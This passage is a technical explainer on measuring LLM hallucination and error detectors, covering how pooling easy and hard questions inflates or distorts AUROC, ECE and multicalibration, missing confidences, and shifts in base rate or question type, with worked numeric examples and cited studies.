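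Switching to a model judge reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, found that measures of hallucination often disagreed with human judgments across 37 models, and that grading by GPT-4 worked best overall. But Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model both judges the answers and supplies the detector's score, its errors in the two roles will probably be related and inflate the detector's AUROC. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare two ways to use a small set of human labels to correct an average based on a judge's verdicts. One inverts the judge's error rates, much as Hanada and Futami do. The other measures the judge's average error on the human-labelled answers and subtracts it. With the second method, if the judge marks 70% of 10,000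 answers right, and on 300 of them it marks 72% right where people mark 66%, the corrected share is 70 − 6 = 64%. A researcher could apply the same correction in each bin before computing the ECE, given enough human labels per bin.

### Easy and hard questions in one test

Even with perfect labels, combining different kinds of questions can change both measures. Suppose answers 1 to 5 in the ten-answer example came from an easy set of questions and answers 6 to 10 from a hard one. Four of the first five answers are right, and two of the last five are.

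| Detector | AUROC, all ten | AUROC, easy set | AUROC, hard set | Right answer ranked higher in mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.875 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.857 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.708 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.857 |

Detector C gives all easy answers 0.8 and all hard ones 0.4. It can't tell a right answer from a wrong one in either set, yet its AUROC on the combined test is 0.708. The whole of that advantage comes from the 14 pairs that combine an easy and a hard answer. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

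pooled AUROC = *λ* · AUROC within groups + (1 − *λ*) · AUROC between groups,

where *λ* is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same group. Here *λ* is 10/24. It shrinks quickly as the number of groups grows, and if each question is its own group with only one answer, it is 0.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) applied this to monitors that predict whether an AI agent will fail at its current task. It used data in which the same agent had tried the same task several times. More than 99.93% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC compared different tasks or different agents. A predictor that used only each task's difficulty reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, while the published figures for monitors are 0.85 to 0.94. Within a single task, the difficulty predictor had an AUROC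 of exactly 0.5, and monitors that used the early part of an attempt had 0.50 to 0.55.

Bulut found the same with a classifier that uses the hidden states from only the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 over all problems and 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. Many error detectors, such as semantic entropy, can't do better than chance within a question because they give the question one score, regardless of which sampled answer the user receives. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports AUROC within questions for only three detectors, since the others in its comparison always get 50%.

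Whether this is a defect depends on the use. A reviewer who has time to check only 50 of 1,000 replies benefits from knowing which questions are hard. A system that must choose between two answers to the same question, or decide whether to stop an agent partway through a task, needs a detector that ranks well within a single question or task. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' simulations, stopping attempts early was worthwhile only when the AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

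Pooling can also lower AUROC. Suppose a detector gives right answers 0.9 and wrong answers 0.8 in history, but gives right answers 0.3 and wrong answers 0.2 in mathematics, with equal numbers of all four kinds of answer. Its AUROC is 1 within each subject but 0.75 on the combined test, because every wrong history answer scores higher than every right mathematics answer. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* reports that correcting for such shifts between subjects raised AUROC by 34 points for detectors based on a model's hidden states.

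Pooling scores can even reverse the comparison between two detectors, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which splits each dataset into several parts for testing, contains a small example. On questions with long answers, one detector had the highest average AUROC across the parts, 0.731. Its AUROC on the pooled scores was only 0.688, below another detector's 0.728. Publishing AUROC for each dataset, and averaging those values if a single number is necessary, avoids the problem.

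### Calibration within groups

With the same bins, the ECE of pooled data can't be higher than the weighted average of the groups' ECEs. It can be lower, because errors of opposite sign cancel, as they do when two bins are merged. For example, Detector B's score of 0.6 is 0.2 too low for the easy set and 0.2 too high for the hard one. Narrower bins can't expose these errors, because the scores are the same in both sets.

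Multicalibration, which Valentin and colleagues used for recalibration, is stricter than ordinary calibration. It requires confidences to match the labels on average within every listed group, at every level of confidence. The groups may overlap, so one question can count as both mathematics and high-school level. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) forms the groups by clustering similar prompts or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Its basic algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the squared error, shifts those confidences to match the labels, and repeats until no large error is left.

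The guarantee covers only the listed groups, and it is weaker for small ones. Detommaso and colleagues allow a group a mean squared calibration error of *α* divided by the group's share of all answers. With *α* at 0.01, a group with half of the answers can be off by about 0.14, and one with a tenth of them by about 0.32. Some allowance is hard to avoid because a small group has few labels at each confidence level, and correcting too many small groups fits the confidences to chance patterns in the labels.

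### Answers without a confidence

Models sometimes fail to state a confidence, for instance because the reply ends too early or doesn't follow the requested format. Researchers often leave these answers out. Ni and colleagues, for example, compute accuracy over all responses but ECE and AUROC only over those with a valid confidence, so ECE and AUROC cover fewer answers than the accuracy reported with them.

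How a test handles missing confidences matters when they are more common among wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right but gives no confidence for 200 of them, of which only 40 are right. On the other 800 it is right 70% of the time, and its confidences are perfectly calibrated with an AUROC of 0.80. If the missing confidences were entered as 100%, as they were for Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.16 and AUROC would fall to 0.50. Entering them as 0% would instead raise AUROC to 0.83, and is reasonable if the system would withhold those answers anyway. Test results should therefore include how many confidences were missing and how often those answers were right.

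### A change in the base rate

Once a detector is in use, the questions may differ from those in the test. The simplest case is a change in the base rate alone, with scores distributed as before among right answers and among wrong ones. AUROC then stays the same, but each score's odds of being right are multiplied by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × [ new base rate / (1 − new base rate) ] / [ old base rate / (1 − old base rate) ].

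If the base rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the overall odds fall from 1.5 to 0.43, so each score's odds should be multiplied by 2/7. A calibrated score of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 8/7, a confidence of 0.53. Detector C's lower score of 0.4 should become 0.16. If C keeps its old scores, its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.25, but its AUROC stays at 0.708.

The same formula can correct the confidences without a label for every score if you know the new base rate. You could estimate that rate to within about 6 percentage points by grading 200 new answers. If the estimate were 0.36 and the true rate 0.30, the formula would change the 0.8 to 0.60. The correct value is 0.53, so 0.60 is still much closer than 0.8.

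But the base rate can also fall in a way that worsens ranking without affecting calibration. Suppose the questions that detector C scores at 0.8 fall from half of the total to a tenth, while answers at 0.8 are still right 80% of the time and those at 0.4 still right 40% of the time. The base rate drops to 0.44 and C remains perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC falls from 0.708 to 0.573 because most pairs now tie at 0.4. Applying the odds formula here would make C miscalibrated. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to label some of the new answers at different scores and check whether the accuracy at each score has changed.

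### A change in the kind of question

New questions can also change how a detector scores right and wrong answers. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) divides hallucinations into two kinds and shows that the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each is. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.9 on one kind and 0.6 on the other, and their proportions shift from 70:30 to 30:70, the overall AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.69, although the detector works as well as before on each kind.

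*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests this kind of change directly, using 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without more information. It measures 16 detectors on five models. A reply to a vague question counts as right only if the model asks for clarification or declines to answer.

Adding the vague questions to those with a single answer lowered AUROC in 79 of the 80 combinations of detector and model. The exception was sequence probability on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where AUROC rose by 0.007. With all three versions combined, all 16 detectors did worse on every model than on single-answer questions alone. For GPT-4.1, stated confidence was by far the best detector on single-answer questions, with an AUROC of 0.921, but this fell to 0.662 when vague questions were included.

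The models almost never asked for clarification. Their answers kept to one interpretation, so they were probable and consistent but counted as wrong. Questions with several acceptable answers instead lead to low confidence in right answers. On Llama 3.3 70B, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.847 to 0.648 on these questions. The effect was weaker on two smaller models, where a few detectors improved slightly, perhaps because those models had learned only one of the acceptable answers and always gave it.

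Grading mistakes probably don't explain these results, because the judge model agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of the answers checked for each version. The drop for vague questions is partly due to the definition of a right answer, which counted a model as wrong even if it guessed the intended meaning and answered correctly. The detectors therefore had to predict whether a question was clear as well as whether the model knew the answer. None of the 16 detectors was built for that, but users do ask vague questions, and an AUROC measured only on clear questions overstates how well the detectors work on vague ones.
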